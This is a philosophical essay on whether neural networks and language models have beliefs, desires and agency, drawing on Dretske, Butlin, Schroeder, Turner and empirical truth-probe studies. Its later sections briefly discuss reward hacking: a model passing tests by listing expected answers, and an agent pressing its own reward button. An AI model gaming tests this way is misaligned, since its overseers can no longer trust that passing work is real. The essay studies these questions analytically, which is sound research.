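People who monitor a model's activations usually hope to find out what it believes. Dretske holds that a recruited indicator is already a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". On his view, what a sea slug acquires through conditioning differs from a person's belief that there is beer in the fridge mainly because the person has many more beliefs, connected in a richer network. Lockery and Stich found that conditioning in the slug resembles recruitment, but they deny that it produces anything much like a human belief.

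### What conditioning leaves out

Human beliefs can be false, and they can be very specific. In Lockery and Stich's examples, Fred's belief is that there is beer in the fridge, not that there is ale or stout. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would, although Jocasta was his mother. Someone can believe one of two logically equivalent statements without believing the other. Fred can also believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without being able to tell a diamond from a fake.

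Lockery and Stich argue that recruitment provides none of this. Suppose a few of the monarchs a bird eats are harmless because they never stored the poison. Only the foul-tasting monarchs taught the bird anything, so Dretske's theory seems to imply that C represents foul-tasting monarchs and not monarchs in general. But then, if an experimenter rewards a rat for only some of its presses while the light is on, the rat's state should represent only the flashes that led to food. We then couldn't explain why the rat keeps pressing when the light is on and no food comes. If C instead represents whatever sets it off, the disjunction problem returns, because the bird is never wrong.

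The rat is less of a problem than this suggests. Its link forms because food is more likely when the light is on than when it is off, which is true of the light in general and not just of the flashes that food happened to follow. Oedipus is harder, because Jocasta is his mother and no correlation could separate the two. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, adapts an answer from Jerry Fodor. Alex, who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, refuses an invitation to see Hesperus in the morning but would love to see Phosphorus. Alex has two internal symbols for the planet, and only one is linked to the symbols for appearing in the morning. Oedipus could likewise have had two states for one woman. On this account, human beliefs get some of their specificity from how states connect with one another rather than from what each state indicates.

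### Representations and relays

William Ramsey doubts that recruited states represent anything. He argues that such a state works as a relay, since it responds to one thing and sets off another. As Rupert restates the argument, the relations that Dretske relies on also occur in thermostats and the immune system, where calling a state a representation explains nothing. For Ramsey, acquiring a function through learning doesn't make the state a representation, because it still only passes a cause along. He gives the example of someone who plants a tree for shade, which makes use of a dependable link between trees and shade without making the tree represent anything.

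Rupert replies that this reasoning would eliminate too much. Electrostatic forces act everywhere, including in the copying of DNA, but biologists can still explain things by mentioning nucleic acids. Ramsey's deeper worry is that the state does the same job in a brain as in a thermostat. Rupert answers that a mental representation has to meet three conditions that a relay does not:

- It belongs to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behavior.
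- It contributes to that behavior partly through its capacity to track something, for example by guiding behavior toward the thing it tracks.
- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processing, such as backpropagation.

The last condition excludes little, since a tiny network trained by backpropagation to run a furnace would meet it. What the account excludes therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "intelligent behavior", which Rupert leaves to cognitive scientists to define.

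Unlike a representation, a relay can't be wrong about anything. Millière and Buckner argue that once a history of selection sets a standard of correctness, researchers can test whether a misrepresentation caused a particular mistake. Suppose a model is given a sentence with a singular subject and produces a plural verb. If researchers use a probe and find that the activations encode the subject as plural, and shifting them toward "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably erred because it misrepresented the subject. Ramsey could reply that a stuck thermostat, which is only a relay, explains a cold house in much the same way.

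Rupert's discussion of vision suggests a stronger answer. Cells that respond to edges help a person see a table, and the person can then put a cup on it or use it to bar the door. If C leads to only one output, saying that C represents F adds little to saying that C triggers M. But if C contributes to many outputs, each suited to F, we can use what C represents to predict its effect on an output we haven't yet examined.

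### Reasoning that works for any content

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) explains why some systems can put a state to more uses than others. A step in a computation is content-specific if it is reliable only because of what its particular input and output represent. For example, going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" works only because dogs bark, and this step gives no guidance about parrots. By contrast, concluding that Abe flies because all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow follows a pattern that works for any subject.

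A basic deep network, such as an image classifier, works largely through content-specific steps. The steps it uses to label some pictures "train" don't help it label others "cherry". This approach becomes impractical when the right output depends on the past. If an animal has checked ten trees for ripe fruit, there are 1,024 possible combinations of results, and a system that relies only on such steps has to handle each combination separately. A system that stores the ten results can look up the one it needs.

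Shea describes game-playing networks with a store of this kind. They record each situation they encounter and the reward that followed, then evaluate a new situation by averaging the rewards from the most similar ones. The procedure is the same whatever the situations contain, although it slows down as memories accumulate. Another network with an external memory learned to identify who played a given role in a story, even when the answer went against the correlations in its training.

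On Shea's view, human concepts take part in both kinds of processing. The rat's state takes part in only one content-specific step, from the light to the bar. A person who believes that a light is on can also use that belief to work out why the electricity bill is high.

Language models already have some general-purpose steps. An induction head continues a repeated pattern whatever the tokens are, and Millière and Buckner describe models that track which attribute belongs to which thing by giving the two a matching internal label. Step-by-step reasoning might add more, because it puts each intermediate result into the text, where any later step can use it. But a model that writes "Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies" may just be relying on a learned association between sparrows and flying. A better test would be to tell it that all sparrows swim and see whether it concludes that Abe swims.

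### Four marks of belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling a language model's state belief-like. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** a probe that reads the state is usually right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the readings are consistent with one another, survive rephrasing, and extend to statements built with "not", "and" and "or".
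- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different topics.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in a way that suits a belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy and coherence are not enough, because properties other than truth can satisfy both. For instance, "believed by most Westerners" coincides with "true" on most statements that researchers can label with confidence.

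### Accuracy and coherence

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements about animals. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so chance is 0.5. All four probes scored 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the model acquired the distinction in training. Wording alone doesn't explain the result either, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers with access only to the wording performed close to chance on most such datasets.

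Probes are less accurate when a model has to work out whether a statement is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes were nearly perfect on statements about which country a city is in. On statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, the AUROC was 0.82. On equations with three operations, it was 0.59 when the model was asked whether the equation was correct. The study didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so the low scores may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge rather than beliefs that the probes missed.

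To test coherence, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applied them to the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold.

The result also depends on the layer. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers it ranked them correctly. Comparisons of size seem harder. Anything that believes seven is larger than two should also believe that two is smaller than seven, but *How High Is 0.6?* cites a 2023 result in which probes trained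 on "larger than" sentences correctly classified only 7% of "smaller than" sentences in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Uniformity and use

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on seven datasets and found that most failed on the other datasets, and that training on a mixture didn't solve the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer across most of its domains, which included empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Transfer failed for sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well.

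The studies may have measured different things. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* groups the 2025 study with work on whether a model's own answers are correct, which is a separate question from whether a statement it reads is true. Results are mixed even for statements. A probe trained on sums with one operation separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, but a probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on counting over five.

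Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because it helps researchers read beliefs on new topics. A model that tracked truth differently in each domain would still have beliefs in some sense. Failures of uniformity therefore count more against our ability to measure beliefs than against their existence.

Use is more central to belief and harder to establish. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) says that its truth classifiers appear to meet this requirement, partly because their readings stayed stable when models were instructed to deceive. That is good evidence that the classifiers don't just detect the answer a model is about to give, but it doesn't show that the state they detect helps to produce answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* intervened on the activations and found that directions specific to one domain steered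 the output more effectively than general ones, so the most influential directions were not the most uniform across domains.

Pandey found that silencing certain attention heads in Gemma-2-2B strongly affected whether the model deferred to users' errors but hardly affected its judgments of fact. This raises a related difficulty, because a belief that a claim is false should affect both.

### Whether one change carries over

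Beliefs also affect other beliefs, so changing one should change what follows from it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, then asking the model what to bring when going out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the change has carried over to its advice.

The Othello experiments come closest to this, since changing one disc in the model's activations also changed which moves it predicted. The results are less clear for facts about the world. For example, the experiment that pushed a city's activations away from its true location didn't establish that the models then named the country at the new location. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* mentions a finding by Schouten and colleagues that adding a premise to the text can change a probe's reading of the statement after it.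 So new information can affect a related state, though the change doesn't have to follow logically from the premise.

### Belief in behavior

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested coherence and use without looking inside the models. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for three judgments of probability and 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a decision M, they assumed that

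logit P(M | z) = α + β logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)).

The ratio of α to β sets the cutoff at which the model is equally likely to choose either option, and β sets how sharp it is. With a cutoff of 1/3 and β at 5, a model would choose M 97% of the time when z is 0.5 and 3% of the time when z is 0.2. A cutoff of 1/3 is right for a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't.

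In the most capable models, a value of z inferred from one group of responses predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time (chance is 50%). The predictions also worked for kinds of decision and areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models did much worse, and often set a higher cutoff when the same choice appeared as a bet.

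Goldstein and Levinstein hold that language models have robust internal representations, but they were unsure whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for belief. Smolin and Wilder found considerable stability within single cases. They also found that for two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning text the model had already written. Some of these beliefs therefore seem to belong to one run of a model rather than to its weights.

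### History or organization

By these requirements, capable language models have something like beliefs about simple facts. Their readings are accurate and, in the larger models, coherent under negation, but only partly uniform. There is strong behavioral evidence that the models use these states, but the evidence from inside the network is patchy. None of these experiments identifies a single state that meets all four requirements.

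That verdict depends on how the models are organized now. An accidental duplicate with the same weights would get the same score on every test, so a state can have these marks of belief without having been recruited. Bao and colleagues' comparison with random weights shows that training produced the organization, but any other process that produced the same weights would have produced it too. Recruitment also isn't enough for belief. The sea slug's state has the history that Dretske requires, but the slug has no other beliefs for it to be consistent with, and the state contributes to only one kind of movement.

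History may still determine what a belief is about. The accuracy test compares readings with the facts, so it assumes that the state is supposed to track the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may instead track coherence or likelihood. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the state that followed the raters' approval would agree with the truth 90 times, so it would look like a slightly unreliable belief about the facts. The network's present organization doesn't determine whether that state is a false belief about the Great Wall or a true belief about the raters. If a history of selection does determine this, as Millière and Buckner's account implies, then two networks could score the same on all four marks and still differ in which of their beliefs are false.

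## Whether reward gives a network desires and reasons

A belief does not produce behavior by itself. Dretske's rat presses the bar only if it is in state C and hungry. The reasons people give for their actions usually include both a belief and a desire. For example, Fred goes to the fridge because he thinks there is beer in it and he wants some. Even if some of a network's states are beliefs, it has reasons of this kind only if something in it functions as a desire.

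In Dretske's account of desire (*Explaining Behavior*, chapter 5), hunger is an internal state that makes a rat receptive to food, so that getting food strengthens whatever behavior led to it. A rat that has just eaten its fill would learn little from the same food. Hunger therefore helps to explain which behaviors the rat learns, and it is a desire for food because food is the result it makes rewarding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes the view as the claim that desires determine which states of affairs drive learning from reward, and adds that Dretske didn't develop it into a complete theory of desire.

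On the most widely held alternative, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Dennis Stampe objected with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and becomes so nervous that they serve that way. The player is disposed to double-fault but doesn't want to. Dretske's account gets this case right, because a double fault wouldn't reinforce the serve that led to it.

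*Content, intention, and explanation* raises a difficulty that matters more for networks: even if Dretske can explain single pieces of behavior, he has trouble with long sequences whose steps contribute to a goal. The rat gets food as soon as it presses the bar. But someone who wants tea has to fill the kettle, and filling a kettle is not rewarding in itself. Dretske has to show how the tea at the end explains the first step.

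### Where the hunger would be

In reward-driven training, one program computes the reward and another changes the weights. Outputs that the reward program scores highly become more likely, and the network has no state comparable to an animal's full stomach that could stop this. If the developers switched to a program that rewarded short answers, the network would start learning to give short answers, much as a rat starts learning from water rewards when it becomes thirsty. The part of the system that corresponds to D therefore seems to be the reward program, which is no longer running when people use the network.

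One could instead look for D in the network's response to its instructions. A model trained on many tasks reads a different instruction each time, and some internal state G records the task. G resembles hunger in one way, because it combines with C to produce M. A model that notices a bug will fix it if told to repair the program, but only mention it if told to write a review.

But G doesn't make any result rewarding. If the reward program gave points for French replies whenever the instruction asked for German, training would link G to French replies. Hunger is different, because no rule an experimenter adopts will make food reinforce a rat that has no appetite. G indicates which results the program will reward, so it is closer to a belief about the task than to a desire. On Dretske's account, a reward-trained network may therefore have many links that reward selected but no desire of its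 own that explains the selection.

### Outputs learned for what they lead to

Butlin approaches a similar question differently, by asking which systems pursue goals at all. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions on recruitment, but it resembles Radioman, a character imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. In the version retold in Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), he gets no pleasure from this and can't say why he does it. Similarly, AlexNet labels every panda it is shown, and nothing further depends on the label.

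Butlin traces this to two features of supervised training. The feedback specifies the correct output for each picture, and the network's outputs have no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, which doesn't show what the best output would have been, and each output helps determine the next input. DQN, a 2015 network, learned to play Atari games this way. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were joystick moves, and its reward was the change in the score. A move might leave the score unchanged and still be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible.

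DQN copes with this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. It then chooses the action with the highest estimate. After each move, training shifts the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there according to current estimates, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

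Suppose a player starts in a hallway with a coin and a key. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key earns nothing, but the player can then open a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let each update move an estimate halfway to its target.

| Game played | Estimate for coin | Estimate for key | Estimate for chest |
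|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Key, then chest | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Key, then chest | 0.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After many games of both kinds | 1 | 9 | 10 |

In the second game, the key's error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate doesn't change. In the third, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, because the estimate for the chest is now 5. From then on the player prefers the key, although taking it has never earned a point. If γ were 0, the estimate for the key would stay at 0 and the player would take the coin.

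The link from seeing the key to taking it forms because of what taking the key makes possible, which is what Dretske needed in the kettle example. It would not have formed if the chest had been empty. Butlin calls the worth of an output for later reward its instrumental value. On his "instrumental view", a system is an agent only if it learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must respond to how outputs change later inputs, and must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

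Butlin connects this view to the theory of functions. A heart has a function, and so do AlexNet's weights, because training kept the ones that had the right effects. But a heart has no goals. For Butlin, a goal belongs to a whole system that interacts with its surroundings over time, and we can judge what the system does by that goal. For example, taking the key was a good move because it led to the chest.

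### Copies, frozen systems and predictors

The instrumental view gives definite verdicts on several other kinds of system.

| System | How its outputs came about | Dretske's conditions | Instrumental view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Trained on correct labels for separate pictures | Met | Not an agent |
| DQN | Trained by passing reward back through sequences of moves | Met | Agent |
| R-Max | Learns a model of its surroundings and searches ahead in it | Met | Agent |
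| Planner | Searches ahead in a model that a programmer supplied | Not met | Not an agent |
| Copy of DQN | Trained to reproduce DQN's move on each screen | Met | Not an agent |
| Pretrained language model | Trained to predict the next word | Met | Not an agent |

A system can count as an agent without representing where its actions lead. A system using Monte Carlo control, for example, plays many complete games, averages the total reward that followed each action, and favors the actions with the highest averages. If picking up a key tends to come before a reward of 10 points, the average for that action rises, even though the system has no record that keys open chests. By contrast, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next.

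Engineers often stop a system's learning once it plays well enough. Butlin prefers to define agency through actions, and actions through how they came about, rather than require that an agent still be able to learn. A DQN whose learning has stopped still takes the key because of its training, so taking the key is still an action. This definition also implies that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

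The copy of DQN is the hardest case. It makes the same moves as DQN, and instrumental value explains those moves in a sense, because it explains why DQN made them. Butlin answers that the copy's own training was insensitive to instrumental value, and that instrumental value affected only the source of the training data.

It is difficult to draw this line in current practice. A common policy-gradient rule for a whole attempt is

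Δθ = ηR Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where θ stands for the weights, R is the reward for the attempt, and the sum runs over its steps. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed attempts change nothing, and each successful attempt changes the weights exactly as supervised training on that attempt would. So a company that collects a model's successful attempts and fine-tunes the model on them is making a reinforcement learning update under another name. The update would also be the same if the attempts came from an identical copy running on another computer.

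A better reading of Butlin is therefore that the results of the attempts must affect what the network learns, regardless of whether the training is called supervised or whether the network itself made the attempts. The copy of DQN doesn't meet this requirement because it learns every move that DQN made, whether or not the move led to anything good.

Pretrained language models also fail this test. During pretraining, the next passage of text is the same whatever the model predicts. When the model later writes a long reply, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so planning ahead would help. But its training did not select outputs for their effect on later ones. Butlin adds that a model good at predicting conversation has part of what an agent needs. If it could also evaluate the ways a conversation might go and choose its words accordingly, it would be acting instrumentally.

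### Models trained on long tasks

When Butlin wrote in 2022, the usual example of reinforcement learning in a language model was fine-tuning on people's judgments of single replies. Developers now also train models on multi-step tasks that involve tools. For example, a model might search files, run a program, read the error message, change the code and rerun it, then receive a reward at the end if the tests pass.

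Suppose the model can either read the error message before editing or edit straight away. Reading earns nothing. If it reads first, its edit works 60% of the time, and otherwise 20% of the time. Let p be the probability that it reads first, set by a single adjustable number through the same S-shaped function as in the bar-pressing network. With a reward of 1 for success, the average change in that number is

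η p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.2),

which is 0.1η when p is 0.5. If the message were no help, the two success rates would be equal and the average change would be 0. Training has made reading the message more likely because of what it makes possible later. This is learning for instrumental value, of the same kind as in Monte Carlo control, so on Butlin's criterion a model trained like this is an agent.

The verdict applies to some of the model's outputs more than others. Butlin accepts that not everything an agent does is an action. A pretrained model would already continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so later reward may have had nothing to do with that output. But reward may have done a lot to make the model read the error message first. The same model could therefore perform an action in one line of its output and merely continue a pattern in the next.

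A model rewarded only for single replies is a less clear case. If each word counts as an output, early words change the input for later ones, and a reward for the whole reply can select words for what they lead to. If the whole reply counts as one output and the exchange then ends, the case is more like the slot machines. Butlin counts whole sentences as the outputs of translation programs, but it isn't obviously right to count the whole reply as one output when a model reasons for several pages before answering.

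The reasoning itself can be purely instrumental. In the model that Hanna and Corrado use, an unrewarded thought action has value γv, where v is the value of acting from the new internal state, so its value comes entirely from what it makes possible. Thinking is useful only to an agent that could still do better. They prove that an optimal policy would never think, because it would already choose the right action and thinking would delay the reward.

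### Searching ahead

If the chest in the hallway game is suddenly empty, DQN's learning rule takes several games to change the player's choice. Starting with the final estimates in the table, the player takes the key and finds nothing in the chest. The estimate for the chest falls to 5, but the estimate for the key stays at 9 until the next game. The player opens six empty chests before the estimate for the key falls to about 0.98, below the 1 point for the coin.

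R-Max keeps two tables, one for what each action leads to and one for the reward to expect in each situation. It chooses an action by working through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps. If someone changes the reward entry for the chest from 10 to 0, the value of taking the key becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the system takes the coin in the next game.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead in a model like this have a form of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The example makes this plausible, because "the key gives access to the chest" and "the chest is worth 10" combine to select an action, much as Fred's belief and desire do. The example also helps answer the complaint about Dretske that a learning history explains only how a link formed, not why someone acted just now. In R-Max, both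 entries contribute to the choice when it is made, and changing either can change the choice. This gives the states the right pattern of influence, but it doesn't answer the exclusion problem, because the computer still only compares numbers.

R-Max also has a better candidate for a desire than DQN. The entry for the chest stays in the system after training and directs it toward one result over another. But the entry is also an estimate that the system corrects to match the rewards it receives, which is how we expect a belief to behave. If the chest stops giving rewards, a desire for what was in it should persist, but the entry drops to 0.

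*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, so looking ahead is essential to agency in general. This seems to reverse Butlin's verdict on a planner with a ready-made model. The planner can work out what would happen if it took the key, so it should count as an agent even though it learned nothing. DQN is a borderline case because it estimates how much reward would follow an action but not what would happen. The choice between the two definitions depends partly on whether we want agency to explain where a system's behavior came from or how flexible that behavior is now.

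### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's suggestion into the reward theory of desire, which holds that to want something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward. The theory treats moving toward what we want and enjoying it as common effects of desire, not part of desire itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the odd consequence that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires.

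Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the theory with Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back correctly as his partner approaches. She smiles, his brain releases a learning signal, and he becomes more likely to step that way again. Juan therefore wants her to smile, or wants something the smile stands for, such as her approval. He still has this desire while asleep, because his reward system is still organized so that representing her approval would produce the signal. According to Pober, Schroeder compares this to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch whether or not it is on.

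Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies the theory to computers and defends it partly with a study of hospitalized heroin addicts. The addicts pressed a lever three thousand times within 45 minutes to get doses of morphine as small as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but wouldn't do the same for salt water. This is good evidence that something can be a reward without giving pleasure. It doesn't show that learning is more basic to desire than action is, because the addicts did act. To support that claim, Tan relies on Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who can't move but are delighted by sunshine and saddened by storms.

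Tan concludes that actor-critic systems can plausibly have desires. In these systems, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates V(s), the reward to expect from situation s. The learning signal for both is

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s).

In the hallway game, suppose the actor takes the coin and the key equally often, and the critic has learned that holding the key is worth 10 and standing in the hallway is worth 5. Taking the key then gives δ = 0 + 9 − 5 = 4, and taking the coin gives δ = 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, so the actor becomes more likely to take the key.

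The theory requires a representation of the desired thing to drive the learning. Having the key meets this condition, because the critic's own estimate of the new situation produces the signal. Opening the chest may not meet it, because the game adds 10 points when the chest opens, whether or not any state in the network represents that event. This is a problem for Tan, because the reward theory is about intrinsic desires, that is, desires for things wanted for their own sake, and the key is useful only as a means. We could avoid the problem by counting the game's scoring program as part of the system, but then disconnecting the program would remove the desire.

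Pober's revision fits the critic better. The brain's reward system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected. Schroeder and Arpaly identify desires with the part that registers received reward, while Pober identifies them with the part that predicts it. In Pober's example, Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Schroeder and Arpaly's view seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, since her reward system would have found them rewarding whenever she ate them. On Pober's view, she began to want them after tasting them, because that is when she began to expect reward from them, and this sounds right. If Pober is correct, the critic's estimates are the natural place to look for a network's desires.

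Neither version does much to show that a network in use has desires. Developers can discard the critic after training, and some methods for training language models have no critic and instead compare each attempt with the average of several others. In either case, the released model, unlike Juan asleep, has nothing in it that would produce a learning signal if the right representation occurred. It therefore has no desires according to the reward theory, although it is still an agent on Butlin's view.

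According to Pober, Schroeder locates the reward system in brain structures that also send signals to the regions that start movements, so what drives learning also helps to produce action. In an actor-critic system, by contrast, the separate critic affects the actor only by changing its weights. DQN is closer to the brain in this respect, because it uses the same estimates to produce the learning signal and to choose the move.

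### Whether a trained network aims at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that even if reward produces a network's desires, the network won't necessarily want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner doesn't expect reinforcement learning to make reward an agent's main motive.

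Imagine a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The button triggers an update that strengthens whatever processing led to the action. That processing concerns the trash and the can, so the robot becomes better at noticing trash and more inclined to pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press it itself. But its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek updates, and pressing the button might turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

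Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce networks that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. This is the problem of the monarchs and viceroys applied to aims. Similarly, natural selection selected for reproductive success but mostly produced animals that want other things.

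Turner's argument is convincing as long as the task and the reward always go together. When they diverge during training, training no longer selects for both equally. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a network that gave the 50 true answers would earn 40 points, because raters rejected five of them, and one that gave the 50 approved answers would earn 50. Training would then favor approval over truth. Even so, a network that tracks raters' approval isn't yet aiming at the number that the training program records. Training would select for that aim only if it included occasions when the network could raise the number by some other means, and did.

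A model that passes a set of tests by listing the expected answers has found an unintended way to earn reward. It might do this because it wants reward, or because it has learned a habit of doing whatever makes tests pass, so cheating alone doesn't show that a model wants reward.

Turner was mainly discussing methods that learn without a model of the environment, and acknowledged not having analyzed pretrained language models. These models are an important exception. The robot had no thoughts about reward for early training to strengthen, but a language model has already learned about reinforcement learning from text before its own begins. If it sometimes reasons about what would score well, and scores better when it does, training will make such reasoning more common.

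Turner and Butlin can both be right, because they mean different things by a goal. For Butlin, a system's goal is whatever its outputs were selected for promoting, which is reward, and he says he isn't describing what someone has in mind when they act. Turner means what the trained system steers toward when its circumstances change. If the robot keeps collecting trash after its trainer has left, it is still doing what training selected, and it is also aiming at clean floors.

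### Looking for plans and goals inside

Behavior alone often can't distinguish a system that looks ahead from one that has learned many useful habits, so researchers have begun to look for plans in the activations. In 2019, Guez and colleagues reported that computations resembling planning could emerge in a network trained without an explicit model of its environment. In 2025, Bush and colleagues applied interpretability methods to the same approach. According to Hanna and Corrado, the network had learned to propose possible sequences of future actions internally and evaluate them.

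This matters for Butlin's later claim about reasons, because the network was trained with a model-free method, like DQN's, but seems to do something like what R-Max does. If searching ahead is what makes a system act for reasons, we can't tell whether a system acts for reasons just from the algorithm used to train it. Proposing sequences of actions is evidence that the network has plans. Evaluating those sequences comes closer to desire, because the evaluation determines which plan the network follows.

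Other experiments on trained networks support weaker conclusions. Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, but it learned only to predict legal moves and was not rewarded for winning. The direction that makes DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama model backtrack is even less like a desire. Adding it to the model's activations produces one kind of output, and nobody has shown that the model backtracks to achieve something, so for now the backtracking is best described as a learned response.

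An experiment on the hallway game could separate these possibilities. Suppose a larger version has a chest in one corner and a fountain in another, and researchers find a state that differs depending on which one the agent is heading for. They copy the "fountain" state into an agent heading for the chest, and repeat this from many starting points, including some where a wall blocks the usual route. A learned response such as "turn left here" would take the agent to the fountain from only a few of those points. If the agent reaches it from nearly all of them, by whatever route is open, the state plays much of the role of a desire, and the researchers could then ask which rewards in training gave it that role.
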